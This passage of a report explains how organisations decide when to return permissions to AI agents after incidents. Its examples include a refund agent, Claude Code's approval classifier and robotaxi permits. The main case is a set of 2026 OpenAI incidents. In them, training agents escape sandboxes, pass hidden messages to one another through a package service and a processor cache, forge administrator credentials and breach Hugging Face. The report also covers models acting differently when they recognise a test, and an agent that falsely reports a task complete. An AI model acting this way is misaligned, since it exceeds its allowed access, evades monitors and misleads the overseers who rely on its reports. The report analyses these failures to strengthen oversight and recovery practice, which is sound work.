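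The system's own account of the incident can also mislead approvers. Jarmak describes a resumed coding agent that found a nearly finished task list and no unsaved changes, then declared the task complete, although neither it nor the earlier attempt had changed anything. The list, the workspace and the agent's report agreed because they all came from the same failed attempt. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A language model generated this explanation afterward, when asked for one, so it can't establish why the agent acted, although Crane treats it as a confession. Railway's records of the deletion request are better evidence of what happened.

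### Automated approvers

A program can answer at any hour without getting tired or hurried. In a test where Anthropic planted dangerous commands, the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 (89%), and its block rate didn't fall as sessions went on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives users' "approval fatigue" as a reason for building it.

The classifier did somewhat worse on Anthropic's own benchmarks, cited by Resilient Cyber. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of real traffic and missed 17% of real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its task. Anthropic cautioned that the classifier doesn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* adds that it may allow risky actions when the user's intention is unclear or when it lacks context about the surrounding systems. Both conditions are likely just after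 an incident, when even the engineers don't know what went wrong.

Repeated requests are another weakness. If a dangerous request has a 17% chance of getting through, and each reworded version has the same chance independently, four attempts succeed at least once about 53% of the time:

1 − 0.83⁴ ≈ 0.53

Jarmak argues that retrying until a monitor stops raising warnings selects for whatever the monitor fails to detect. The retailer should therefore require new evidence before anyone can resubmit a refused request.

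These tests also measured judgements about single commands, whereas a returned permission covers many future actions. If the approver runs on the same model as the refund agent, it may misread the same kind of order. The retailer could let an automated approver refuse any request but leave every approval to a person. If the automated approver could approve even order-reading at night, permission would be returned automatically, and a manager would have to authorise that exception beforehand.

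For refunds, the person has to contribute something that the program can't. If the program catches 89% of bad requests and a manager reading the same text catches 13.6% of the ones it misses, together they catch about 90%. A manager who first compares the payment ledger with the customers' account details could do much better, because the error may not appear in the request.

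## What evidence is needed before each permission is returned

The ledger shows the manager where the 40 refunds went. To decide whether the refund agent may send money again, she also has to judge where the next one will go, and that depends on whether somebody has found the fault and removed it. She should decide on each permission separately, because the permissions don't all need the same evidence. For refunds she should ask for four things:

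1. a cause that explains the whole incident
2. a repair that works against that cause and its variants
3. proof that the old credentials fail
4. a comparison of the agent's permissions before and after the change

For permission to read orders, the last two pieces of evidence are usually enough, because reading an order can't send money to anyone. For permission to deploy code, the manager needs all four, plus a list of the programs the agent could change and what each can do.

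### A cause that explains every wrong refund

Suppose the agent sent 400 refunds on the day of the incident, and 40 of them didn't reach the right customers. An engineer finds a corrupted table of account numbers. The table explains the incident only if all 40 customers were in its damaged part and the other 360 were not. If three of the 40 had correct entries, either there is a second fault or the table is the wrong explanation. The cause should also account for the timing, because a table that broke in March doesn't explain refunds that went wrong only in October.

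An explanation can also be too vague. "The model sometimes makes mistakes" would fit any 40 refunds, so it gives the engineer nothing specific to repair. A useful explanation predicts which orders will trigger the fault. The engineer can test it by running the stopped version in an isolated copy of the system that moves no money, using new orders that should trigger the fault and others that shouldn't. If the agent misdirects refunds only for the first group, the explanation is probably right.

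An explanation of the fault such as "the agent confuses customers who share a surname and a postcode" is enough if it predicts the errors. Nobody has to trace the fault to the model's parameters, which is often impossible.

### A repair wider than the incident

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, repaired a fault twice in 2026 but had similar incidents afterwards. Its recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles and describes the first two rounds of incidents. On six occasions in April, Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the vehicles responded to closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

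This time Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could find and fix the root causes. It concluded that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It began installing new software on 16 June and began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. Public freeway rides returned in Phoenix first, with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

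In November, three Waymo robotaxis entered another construction closure, on US Route 101, and a fourth tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from all freeways in the state. The sequence suggests that the first repair handled closed ramps better than coned-off lanes, and that the second still did not cover some construction zones. However, the November incidents may have had a different cause, and the June repair may have prevented other incidents.

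The retailer's tests should therefore go beyond the 40 orders. If the agent confused customers with the same surname and postcode, the tests should include customers who share a phone number, have changed their names, or have two accounts under one email address. Somebody who didn't write the repair should choose these cases and keep some secret until the final test. The engineer should run every test on the stopped version first. If the stopped version passes a test, a pass by the repaired version doesn't show that the repair worked.

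An agent that learns from its work needs to be tested again later. In their survey of agents that update their own memory, tools or models, Chen and colleagues warn that blocking a harmful action doesn't show that its cause is gone. The same influence may return once the agent starts learning again, and they found little research that checks for this. If the refund agent is allowed to keep notes, the retailer should repeat the tests after a few weeks of note-keeping.

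The evidence about credentials is easier to judge because it is a dated record of the tests an employee ran after revoking them. A test from Monday is out of date if an engineer restored the permissions table on Tuesday.

### Comparing permissions automatically

In Amazon's cloud, a *policy* is a document that sets out what an identity may do, and IAM Access Analyzer can compare two policies. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* describes a check that determines whether an updated policy grants new access compared with a reference policy, which can be an earlier version of the same document. AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* lists the request's inputs as the two documents and the policy type. The result is PASS if the check detects no new access and FAIL if it does.

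Let A(d) be the set of requests that document d allows. A PASS means

A(new policy) ⊆ A(reference policy)

Everything therefore depends on the reference. Suppose the retailer keeps all of the agent's permissions in such policies. By 14:40 it has granted the agent permission only to read orders, and an engineer then restores last night's backup.

| Reference policy | Policy under test | Result |
|---|---|---|
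| Permissions before 14:00 | Last night's backup | PASS |
| Permissions at 14:40 | Last night's backup | FAIL |
| Permissions at 14:40, plus a refund grant that a manager has signed | The same permissions | PASS |
| Permissions at 14:40, plus a refund grant that a manager has signed | The same permissions, plus code deployment | FAIL |

In the first row, the agent regains the power to send refunds, deploy code and create keys, and the check passes because the agent had all three permissions the day before. Comparing the policy with the old permissions shows only that the recovery added no others. To detect a revived permission, the retailer has to compare the policy with the reduced set of permissions that remained after the incident, and enlarge that set only when a manager signs a new grant. The retailer must keep the file listing that set where neither the agent nor a restore can overwrite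 it.

A second check suits permissions that should never be returned. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* lists a command that tests whether a policy allows a specified action. If the retailer specifies the creation of API keys, any policy that allows it will fail, even if somebody has added that permission to the reference by mistake. In an example on its security blog, AWS uses this check to reject a policy that would let its holder stop or delete an audit log. In the same example, both checks run whenever a developer proposes a change to the stored policies. A restore can bypass that step, so the retailer should also run both checks after every restore.

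A PASS covers only the two documents compared, and the agent may have authority that appears in neither. If a manager lets the agent deploy code to the billing program again, the comparison shows the deployment permission but not the refunds that the program can send. The check would also miss a higher refund limit in the payment service's own settings. It might also miss the deletion of a separate policy that had forbidden refunds, because the policy under test might not have changed.

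The retailer should therefore repeat the comparison for every identity that the agent can use, and list the programs that act on the agent's requests. An employee should then attempt a forbidden action through each of these identities and programs, using a test account, and confirm that the service refuses it.

### Returning refunds in stages

Even with all four kinds of evidence, the manager can return the refund permission in stages. This lets the retailer observe the agent's choices before they can cost much money. The agent in this example handles 100 refunds a day.

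| Stage | What the agent can do | What the retailer needs before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Read orders and past refunds | The four kinds of evidence |
| Proposed refunds | Draft a refund, which an employee checks and sends from her own account | 300 drafts in a row with the right account and amount |
| Supervised refunds | Send a refund after an employee has approved it | 400 more without an error, including some lost replies and timeouts |
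| Limited refunds | Send refunds of up to $50 without approval, to a total of $500 | A check of every payment against the ledger, and a new grant |

The agent can't create API keys at any stage. It also can't move to the next stage by itself when it reaches the required number; a manager has to issue a new grant each time. If a refund goes to the wrong account, the agent returns to read-only access.

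In the second stage, the agent drafts the refund and an employee sends it, so the retailer learns whether the agent chooses the right account. In the third stage, the agent sends the refund itself, so the retailer also learns whether the agent repeats a request after a lost reply, which drafts can't show.

An employee who only reads the agent's draft may agree too easily. She should look up the customer's account before seeing the agent's choice. At two minutes each, 700 checks take about 23 hours, which is reasonable for a permission that could let the agent lose $20,000 in an afternoon.

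The $500 total covers only ten refunds of $50, so most refunds will need supervision for a while. The manager can raise the total as the record of correct payments grows. Raising the limit per refund needs separate evidence. If large orders more often involve two payment cards or a business account, a thousand correct refunds of $50 are weak evidence that the agent will handle a $500 refund correctly. The agent should go back to proposing refunds for the larger amounts.

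### What a run without errors proves

Let p be the probability that the agent misdirects a refund. If refunds are independent of one another, the chance that n in a row are correct is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5% and solve:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The result is a 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true error rate were higher, the retailer would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

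| Refunds without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong refunds at that rate, at 100 refunds a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1% | One a day |
| 700 | About 0.4% | Three a week |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | One every ten days |

At 100 refunds a day, a run of 300 without an error is still consistent with an average of one wrong payment a day. That run is enough for the next stage only because an employee still approves each refund during that stage. Before the agent works without approval at its old volume, 3,000 refunds without an error seems a more sensible minimum, which would take a month at that rate.

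The count includes only errors that somebody notices. If the employee catches a share s of them, the upper bound on the error rate becomes 3/(ns). If she catches half, 300 refunds with no errors found support a bound of 2% rather than 1%. If she caught only 13.6% of errors, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers caught a dangerous command, the bound would be about 7%.

Repeated attempts weaken the evidence too. An agent with an error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 refunds without an error. If the retailer restarts the count after each failed run without changing anything, the agent has about a 40% chance of passing within ten runs. A failed run should therefore lead to a new investigation, and the manager should see the failed runs as well as the successful one.

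#### When the trials differ from the work

The bound applies only to refunds like those in the trial. Employees may choose simple orders for the first week because they are nervous, or the trial may fall in a quiet month. Suppose the agent fails only on orders paid for from two accounts, and these make up 1 in 1,000 orders. Then 300 refunds will include no such order about 74% of the time:

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

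The bound of 1% is still correct, because the agent's average error rate is 0.1%. But if a holiday offer raises the share of orders that trigger the error to 1 in 20, the error rate rises to 5% even though the agent hasn't changed. Testing more ordinary refunds is an inefficient way to find such a fault. Once the investigators suspect a trigger, they should test it directly. If the agent processes 300 refunds for that type of order without an error, the bound for that type would be about 1%.

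Errors can also come in groups. If one false note in the agent's memory affects every refund to the same customer, 300 refunds to 30 customers are closer to 30 independent trials than to 300, and the bound is nearer 10%. The 40 wrong refunds were probably not independent either. The limit on the total still caps the loss from such a group.

These difficulties are greater for agents than for ordinary programs. In their review of agent platforms, Chen and colleagues argue that no limited set of tests can rule out unsafe behaviour when an agent meets new inputs and combines tools in new ways.

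#### When the agent recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts in which an agent used tools, as the refund agent does.

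There is evidence that recognising a test changes how models behave. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested. This effect may be stronger or weaker in newer models. Neither study involved anything like refunds, so they are a reason for caution, but not evidence that this agent would hide a fault.

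If the agent behaves well whenever it recognises a trial, only the trials it doesn't recognise are evidence of how it behaves otherwise. Suppose it passes all 300 trials but recognises 90% of them. The remaining 30 give an upper bound of 3/30, or 10%, on its failure rate when it doesn't recognise a trial. If it recognises all 300, passing them gives no bound on that rate.

The retailer can reduce the problem by using real orders and keeping the agent's tools the same at every stage. The agent would submit each refund the same way, and the payment service would decide whether to hold it for an employee. The agent then can't tell from its tools whether anyone will check the refund. It could still guess, for instance from an employee's message, so the limits should stay in place after the trials.

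### How California suspends and returns permits

In October 2023, Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, lost its permission to operate driverless cars in California. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) describes the accident that led to the decision. On the evening of 2 October, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and she fell into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath it, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

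The DMV said it suspended Cruise's deployment permit because the company's vehicles were not safe for public operation and the company had misrepresented safety information. At a meeting the day after the accident, Cruise showed officials a video that ended when the vehicle first stopped, and didn't mention that the vehicle then moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. The retailer's manager doesn't have to rely on the applicant in this way, because she checks the ledger herself.

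Cruise could resume commercial operations only after showing that it had corrected the deficiencies that led to the suspension. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) adds that the suspension had no set time limit and that the agency had told Cruise the steps needed to apply for reinstatement. The DMV also suspended Cruise's permit for driverless testing but left its permit for testing with a safety driver in place, so Cruise could still gather evidence without putting a driverless car on the road.

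Cruise resumed driving outside California in stages in 2024. It began in Phoenix with human drivers, and later let the software drive there with a safety driver at the wheel. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi programme, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. The case shows how a regulator can withdraw a permission and set a condition for its return, but not what evidence would have satisfied the DMV.

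California's current rules, adopted on 28 April 2026, are more specific. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises them. A manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to deploy its vehicles commercially. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for ordinary cars. The manufacturer must also prepare a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that its vehicles and how it operates them are safe.

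By the same reasoning as for refunds, 50,000 miles without a given kind of failure put its rate below about one in 16,700 miles. That is useful evidence about common faults, but a pedestrian under a stopped car is far rarer, so the safety case has to cover such events. The regulation, California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, requires manufacturers to spread the miles across the conditions in which the vehicles will operate, so a company cannot collect them all on easy roads.

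The regulator still has to judge whether the evidence is enough. The DMV grants a deployment permit only if testing satisfies it that the vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech points out. The retailer can be more precise because it knows what a wrong refund costs. Before the trial starts, it should write down how many clean refunds it requires, while nobody yet knows whether the agent will reach that number.

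Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, or where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles operate. The November restriction on Waymo was similarly narrow. Waymo could still test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and carry passengers on surface streets, where it was providing more than half a million trips a week. To regain driverless freeway access, it has to show that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The robotaxis had failed in construction zones, so this condition covers variants of the fault as well as the fault itself.

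### When a permission should stay withdrawn

Some permissions shouldn't return even after a long period without errors. If nobody can explain why 40 refunds went to the wrong accounts, nobody can test a repair, and the lack of errors might mean only that the trigger hasn't occurred again. Employees should keep sending the refunds. The retailer can reconsider when someone finds the cause, but shouldn't do so just because time has passed.

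This rule requires engineers to find a cause that predicts which refunds go wrong, and they can often do this with a few hundred test orders. If the retailer demanded an account of the model's inner workings, it would withhold permissions forever, because the behaviour of language models is so hard to explain. Where engineers can't find a predictive cause, they don't know enough about the agent to let it send money without supervision. They can still let it draft refunds, which saves time because an employee can check a draft faster than she can prepare a refund herself.

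In the second case, the engineers have found the fault but not corrected it. If the agent confuses certain customers, for example, they can exclude those customers from the agent's refunds, provided that the payment service can identify them without the agent's help. If the service can't, the agent should not send refunds at all. Telling the agent to "be careful with similar names" counts as a repair only if the tests show that it works.

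In the third case, the agent doesn't need the permission, whether or not the fault has been fixed. A customer-service agent can answer questions and arrange refunds without creating API keys. The retailer can check its logs for the past 90 days, and if the agent never created a key for an assigned task, returning the permission would add risk and no benefit. Even if the agent did create a few, an employee could do that in future. It is also worth checking whether the agent needs permission to deploy code, which it was probably given for an engineer's convenience during installation.

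### Whether a retrained model should inherit anything

If the developers retrain the model on the 40 wrong refunds and the new version gets all of them right, this shows very little, because it was trained on the answers. The developers can tell whether the model learned the general point only by testing it on orders they kept out of the training.

Retraining can change behaviour that nobody meant to change, which is a reason not to let the new version inherit the old one's permissions, even if the two are mostly alike. Chen and colleagues' survey of self-evolving agents cites experiments in which agents became less safe after learning from harmless tasks. It also argues that an update's success on a task is evidence that the update is useful but doesn't authorise wider use. Inheriting the permissions would save time, since the retailer may have 3,000 clean refunds from the old version and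 repeating them would take a month.

When a company with a valid permit wants to change the conditions in which its self-driving cars operate, California requires an updated safety case and 25,000 miles of testing, half the figure for each phase of a first application. This is a sensible approach to raising an AI agent's refund limit, where the agent stays the same and the task changes. It gives weaker support for reducing tests when a new model takes over the old task, because the earlier evidence comes from a different system.

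The retailer can reuse its test orders, list of known triggers and policy checks for the new version. The permissions should not carry over, and the count of clean refunds should restart at zero. The agent can regain permission to read orders within minutes through a grant prepared in advance, but it goes back to proposing refunds rather than issuing them. A smaller change, such as a new greeting in the agent's instructions, may need only the full set of tests and brief supervision.

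Many companies rent their models from a provider that may update them at any time. A grant of permission should therefore name the exact version of the model and of the agent's instructions, and the payment service should refuse refund requests from any other version. The platform that runs the agent has to report which version is running, because the service can't rely on the agent to do so.

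## How OpenAI and Anthropic resumed work after the 2026 incidents

OpenAI stopped and restarted some of its AI systems several times in 2026, after agents broke out of the environments where it trained and tested them. One restart in July came two days after the discovery of a break-in, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day. Later restarts took weeks. OpenAI has published exact times for many of these events, so readers can compare what it repaired with what happened next. But most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which built the systems, investigated them and decided when to restart them.

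### The repair of 5 to 7 July

OpenAI tests how well its models can attack computer systems, partly to decide which safeguards the models need. In one test, ExploitGym, an agent must find and exploit a software flaw while working in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package service. Artifactory could reach the internet because it had to fetch the packages. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the agents had no permission to use the internet, but they had the authority to do so if they could get Artifactory to make requests for them.

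They managed this by 26 May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Agents in separate training runs had also begun leaving each other notes in Artifactory. On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw that gave them an administrator's credentials for the service and created their own administrator accounts.

OpenAI employees saw parts of this weeks before Artifactory failed. Around late May, an internal team observed an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The agents continued for another week, until Artifactory failed under the load late on 4 July.

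On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account, plug-ins that could run commands, and altered settings. They took the service offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They also stopped giving new workloads the credential that many had shared, blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, and restricted what agents could ask Artifactory to do. A rebuilt service was online by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after responders opened a security incident. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

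Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. Another succeeded at 00:06 on 8 July, and by that afternoon the agents had a new message board. They then found Hugging Face credentials publicly exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of its server processes and download four private code repositories. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had also hacked four other services, which it did not name.

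### What the repair left in place

| What the agents had | What OpenAI did by 7 July | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator access to Artifactory | Revoked credentials and blocked the known route | Agents forged administrator credentials on 13 July through a different flaw |
| Internet access through Artifactory | Restricted some kinds of request | Agents regained it on 8 July |
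| A message board | Erased it as a side effect of the rebuild | Agents built another on 8 July |
| A tendency to probe systems and share what they found | Nothing | The same model led the intrusion into Hugging Face |
| Tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved | Nothing | Most of the tasks discussed on the message board were of this kind |

The repair helped with the problem it targeted. Agents that tried to become administrators again on 9 July failed, and did not find another way until 13 July. But OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know that the message board existed or why communication between agents mattered, although one team had seen the board in May and responders had described it in June. The leaders therefore treated the incident as a stolen administrator credential. Information got lost in much the same way between the two Lion Air crews.

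*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post OpenAI published with the report, calls the model mainly responsible "Internal Model 1". OpenAI trained this model in May and June by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for successful results, while agents were using Artifactory to communicate and reach the internet. OpenAI later reviewed the model's written reasoning from one training run and found that probing of systems outside the task and serious cases of agents sharing data both became more common as training went on. The training had rewarded some of this behaviour. Rebuilding Artifactory deleted the agents' messages but did not remove whatever the model had learned from exchanging them.

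A model's tendency to compromise infrastructure depends partly on its setting. After the incident, OpenAI found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold during ExploitGym when the model ran with ChatGPT's production instructions and control software. OpenAI could have restarted the agents with that setup on 7 July, but this would have made the evaluation less useful for its purpose, because OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

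The tasks themselves were another part of the problem. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Removing those 198 tasks before the restart would have been an easy precaution, though the agents might still have probed the sandbox while working on the other tasks.

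OpenAI's two accounts give different dates. The post's timeline lists the rebuilding of Artifactory, the revoking of credentials and the notice to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, under 8 July. The technical report dates them to 5 and 6 July. The report is more likely to be right, because it gives exact times and because OpenAI writes in the post that it restarted the evaluations "with the rebuilt Artifactory service". The evaluations restarted on 7 July, so the rebuild must have finished by then. The timeline probably lists work that was complete by 8 July. On the report's dates, the rebuilt service ran for almost 47 hours before an agent got through it, and the cyber evaluations had not yet resumed for at least most of the first day.

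OpenAI's two accounts, published the same day, also differ on responsibility. In the report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while in the post it writes that they "should have" triggered one.

### The second recovery, from 20 July

By 19 July, agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. Meanwhile, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud secrets store and took control of a machine running Artifactory.

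Some of these agents had used a stolen signing key to become administrators. Other agents had stolen the key on 13 July and left it in a publicly readable part of Artifactory's cache. Anyone holding the key could make new administrator tokens, so revoking tokens one at a time would not have kept the agents out. They also ran on a different model from Internal Model 1, which had led the Hugging Face intrusion. Shutting down only Internal Model 1 would have left the key it had stolen available to the other model.

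Early on 20 July, responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Later that day, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI then stopped far more than it had two weeks earlier.

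| Date | What OpenAI stopped or restarted |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Blocked ExploitGym from running and, at first, denied the sandboxes all outbound connections |
| By 23 July | Shut down all workloads using Internal Model 1's family of models and locked away their weights |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of Internal Model 1 and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Shut down a further saved version from the family |
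| By 18 August | Had completed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release |
| 28 August | Restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run |

OpenAI also removed Artifactory from the sandbox environment instead of repairing it again, and began rebuilding the compromised computing cluster, its database and its storage.

Anyone who has a copy of a model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model. OpenAI moved the saved versions of Internal Model 1's family to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. It found the last active version six days after reporting that the family had been shut down.

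Under this quarantine, the version can't return at all, which is the retailer's strictest rule. OpenAI didn't extend the rule to every related model. It continued developing Astra, its next major model, which is from the same family as the model that ran the agents that reused the signing key on 19 July. OpenAI argued that the two models differed in *post-training*, the later stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. That is a reasonable argument for testing Astra separately, but it doesn't show that Astra lacks the tendency.

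### Returning one workload at a time

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company resumed research. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored "a more limited and secure path for code execution" fairly quickly, then examined each workload (a particular training run, evaluation or other use of a model) to decide whether it could safely resume.

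Some workloads resumed under the new controls, while others needed changes before they could resume. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research to the new environments first. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads had still not resumed. OpenAI also required a review before even lower-risk cyber evaluations could resume. On 7 July, by contrast, it had resumed its cyber evaluations after repairing the one service they depended on.

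OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to assess the models' behaviour and test its safeguards. Starting with smaller runs makes sense because a small run gives a model less to learn from and wastes less if abandoned. The largest run was still on hold on 26 August, when Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was also delaying Astra's release. OpenAI restarted the run two days later, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Because OpenAI did not state what result would end the hold, outsiders can't tell whether the smaller runs had met a threshold or the company had decided that it had waited long enough.

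The two-week pause covered only reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

### Who may stop a run or restart it

On 27 June, people with the power to act received an alert and let the evaluation continue. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. The people paged may end the experiment, and OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

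Under this rule, uncertainty leads to a stop, which reverses the presumption of 27 June. But agents can do a lot in 30 minutes. On 11 July, they posted live credentials to the shared message board within 26 minutes of first extracting secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after its monitors find something, so an hour could pass before anyone has to stop the run. The company says it is building systems that end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

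The rules for restarting are less definite. In its August report, OpenAI said a new protocol will clarify who decides to pause an activity, isolate a system or approve its restoration. It did not say which role would approve a restart, or whether the team that wants the results may approve it.

Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power to examine the model's actions and its available reasoning. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools that involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the Hugging Face intrusion. It also requires monitoring whenever Astra is used with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power spent on running the monitored models, though it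 notes that the figure varies widely.

OpenAI claims that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so a test on the same incident can't show how well they would detect a different one. A page also doesn't stop anything by itself, as the June alert showed.

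OpenAI had already put another model back into use under monitoring. In a 20 July post, it described a model built to work on a task for a long time. Earlier models had usually stopped at the limits of their sandbox and gone back to the user, but this one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI paused the model and redeployed it with a monitor that could interrupt a session. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught far more of the misconduct, and OpenAI rated what they missed as low severity.

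If the monitor pauses a session, the user can review the case and decide whether the model should continue. This keeps a person in charge, but it gives the decision to someone who wants the task finished.

### The September escape

On 20 September, another model reached the internet from a training environment that was supposed to be offline. The date comes from OpenAI's statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). It also fits the first press reports, which appeared on 26 September and described the discovery as less than a week old. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a short Reuters item, gives 2 September, which may be a typo for 20 September.

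The model exploited a mistake in the Domain Name System settings and sent at least 20 questions to an outside chatbot, including one about the capital of France. The harm was slight, but the response was slow. Doan reports in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* that a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and nobody stopped it by hand for more than two hours. That is over four times the 30 minutes that OpenAI had set in August. Perhaps the reviewer assumed that the automatic stop had worked.

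If the run's tool credentials had been short-lived and the monitoring system had needed to keep renewing them, the run could have lost access to its tools even though the automatic stop failed.

OpenAI paused training with tools on its most capable models and announced that it would never resume training the model that had escaped. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, told Bloomberg that the question was whether OpenAI would find the root cause or apply a quick patch and turn training back on.

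#### Eleven days of attacks on its own defences

During the pause, OpenAI assigned teams of agents, running on its best models for cyber work, to look for weaknesses in its research environments. After July, it had reduced the connections through which models might reach the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication services. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services" that gave them limited internet access. They also found ways to escape from virtual machines and to pass messages to each other through a processor's cache. OpenAI deployed patches and tightened its network restrictions, then resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October.

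OpenAI concluded from this exercise that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". A difficult route may therefore remain, or an easy one that the monitors would detect. The defence relies on the monitors working and on someone stopping the run in time, and in September stopping the run took two hours.

OpenAI's statement shows that it had removed live internet access for its most advanced models before 20 September, although some press reports present training without internet access as a new policy from October. The statement also shows that the model escaped from the offline environment OpenAI had built as a replacement. This environment contains saved copies of web pages so that models can still learn to browse and search. By 1 October, OpenAI was enforcing the isolation more firmly. It also made large-scale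 testing by attacking agents part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training and evaluation may proceed.

The October restart is the clearest case among these recoveries of a system running again without a permission it once had. The restarted models can't use the internet, though models trained before the summer could for some tasks. OpenAI plans to keep this restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it didn't explain what those improvements would look like, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. A more specific condition set now would be harder to relax when a training run falls behind a competitor's.

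There are serious objections to isolation on this scale. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) recalls an argument by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He questioned whether the benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, also cited there, wrote in September that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, which need many different tools and resources. OpenAI has partly addressed these objections by cutting off the models but not the researchers. Still, the engineer's account helps explain how a wrong setting could survive the summer's repairs.

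### Anthropic's pause and outside evaluations

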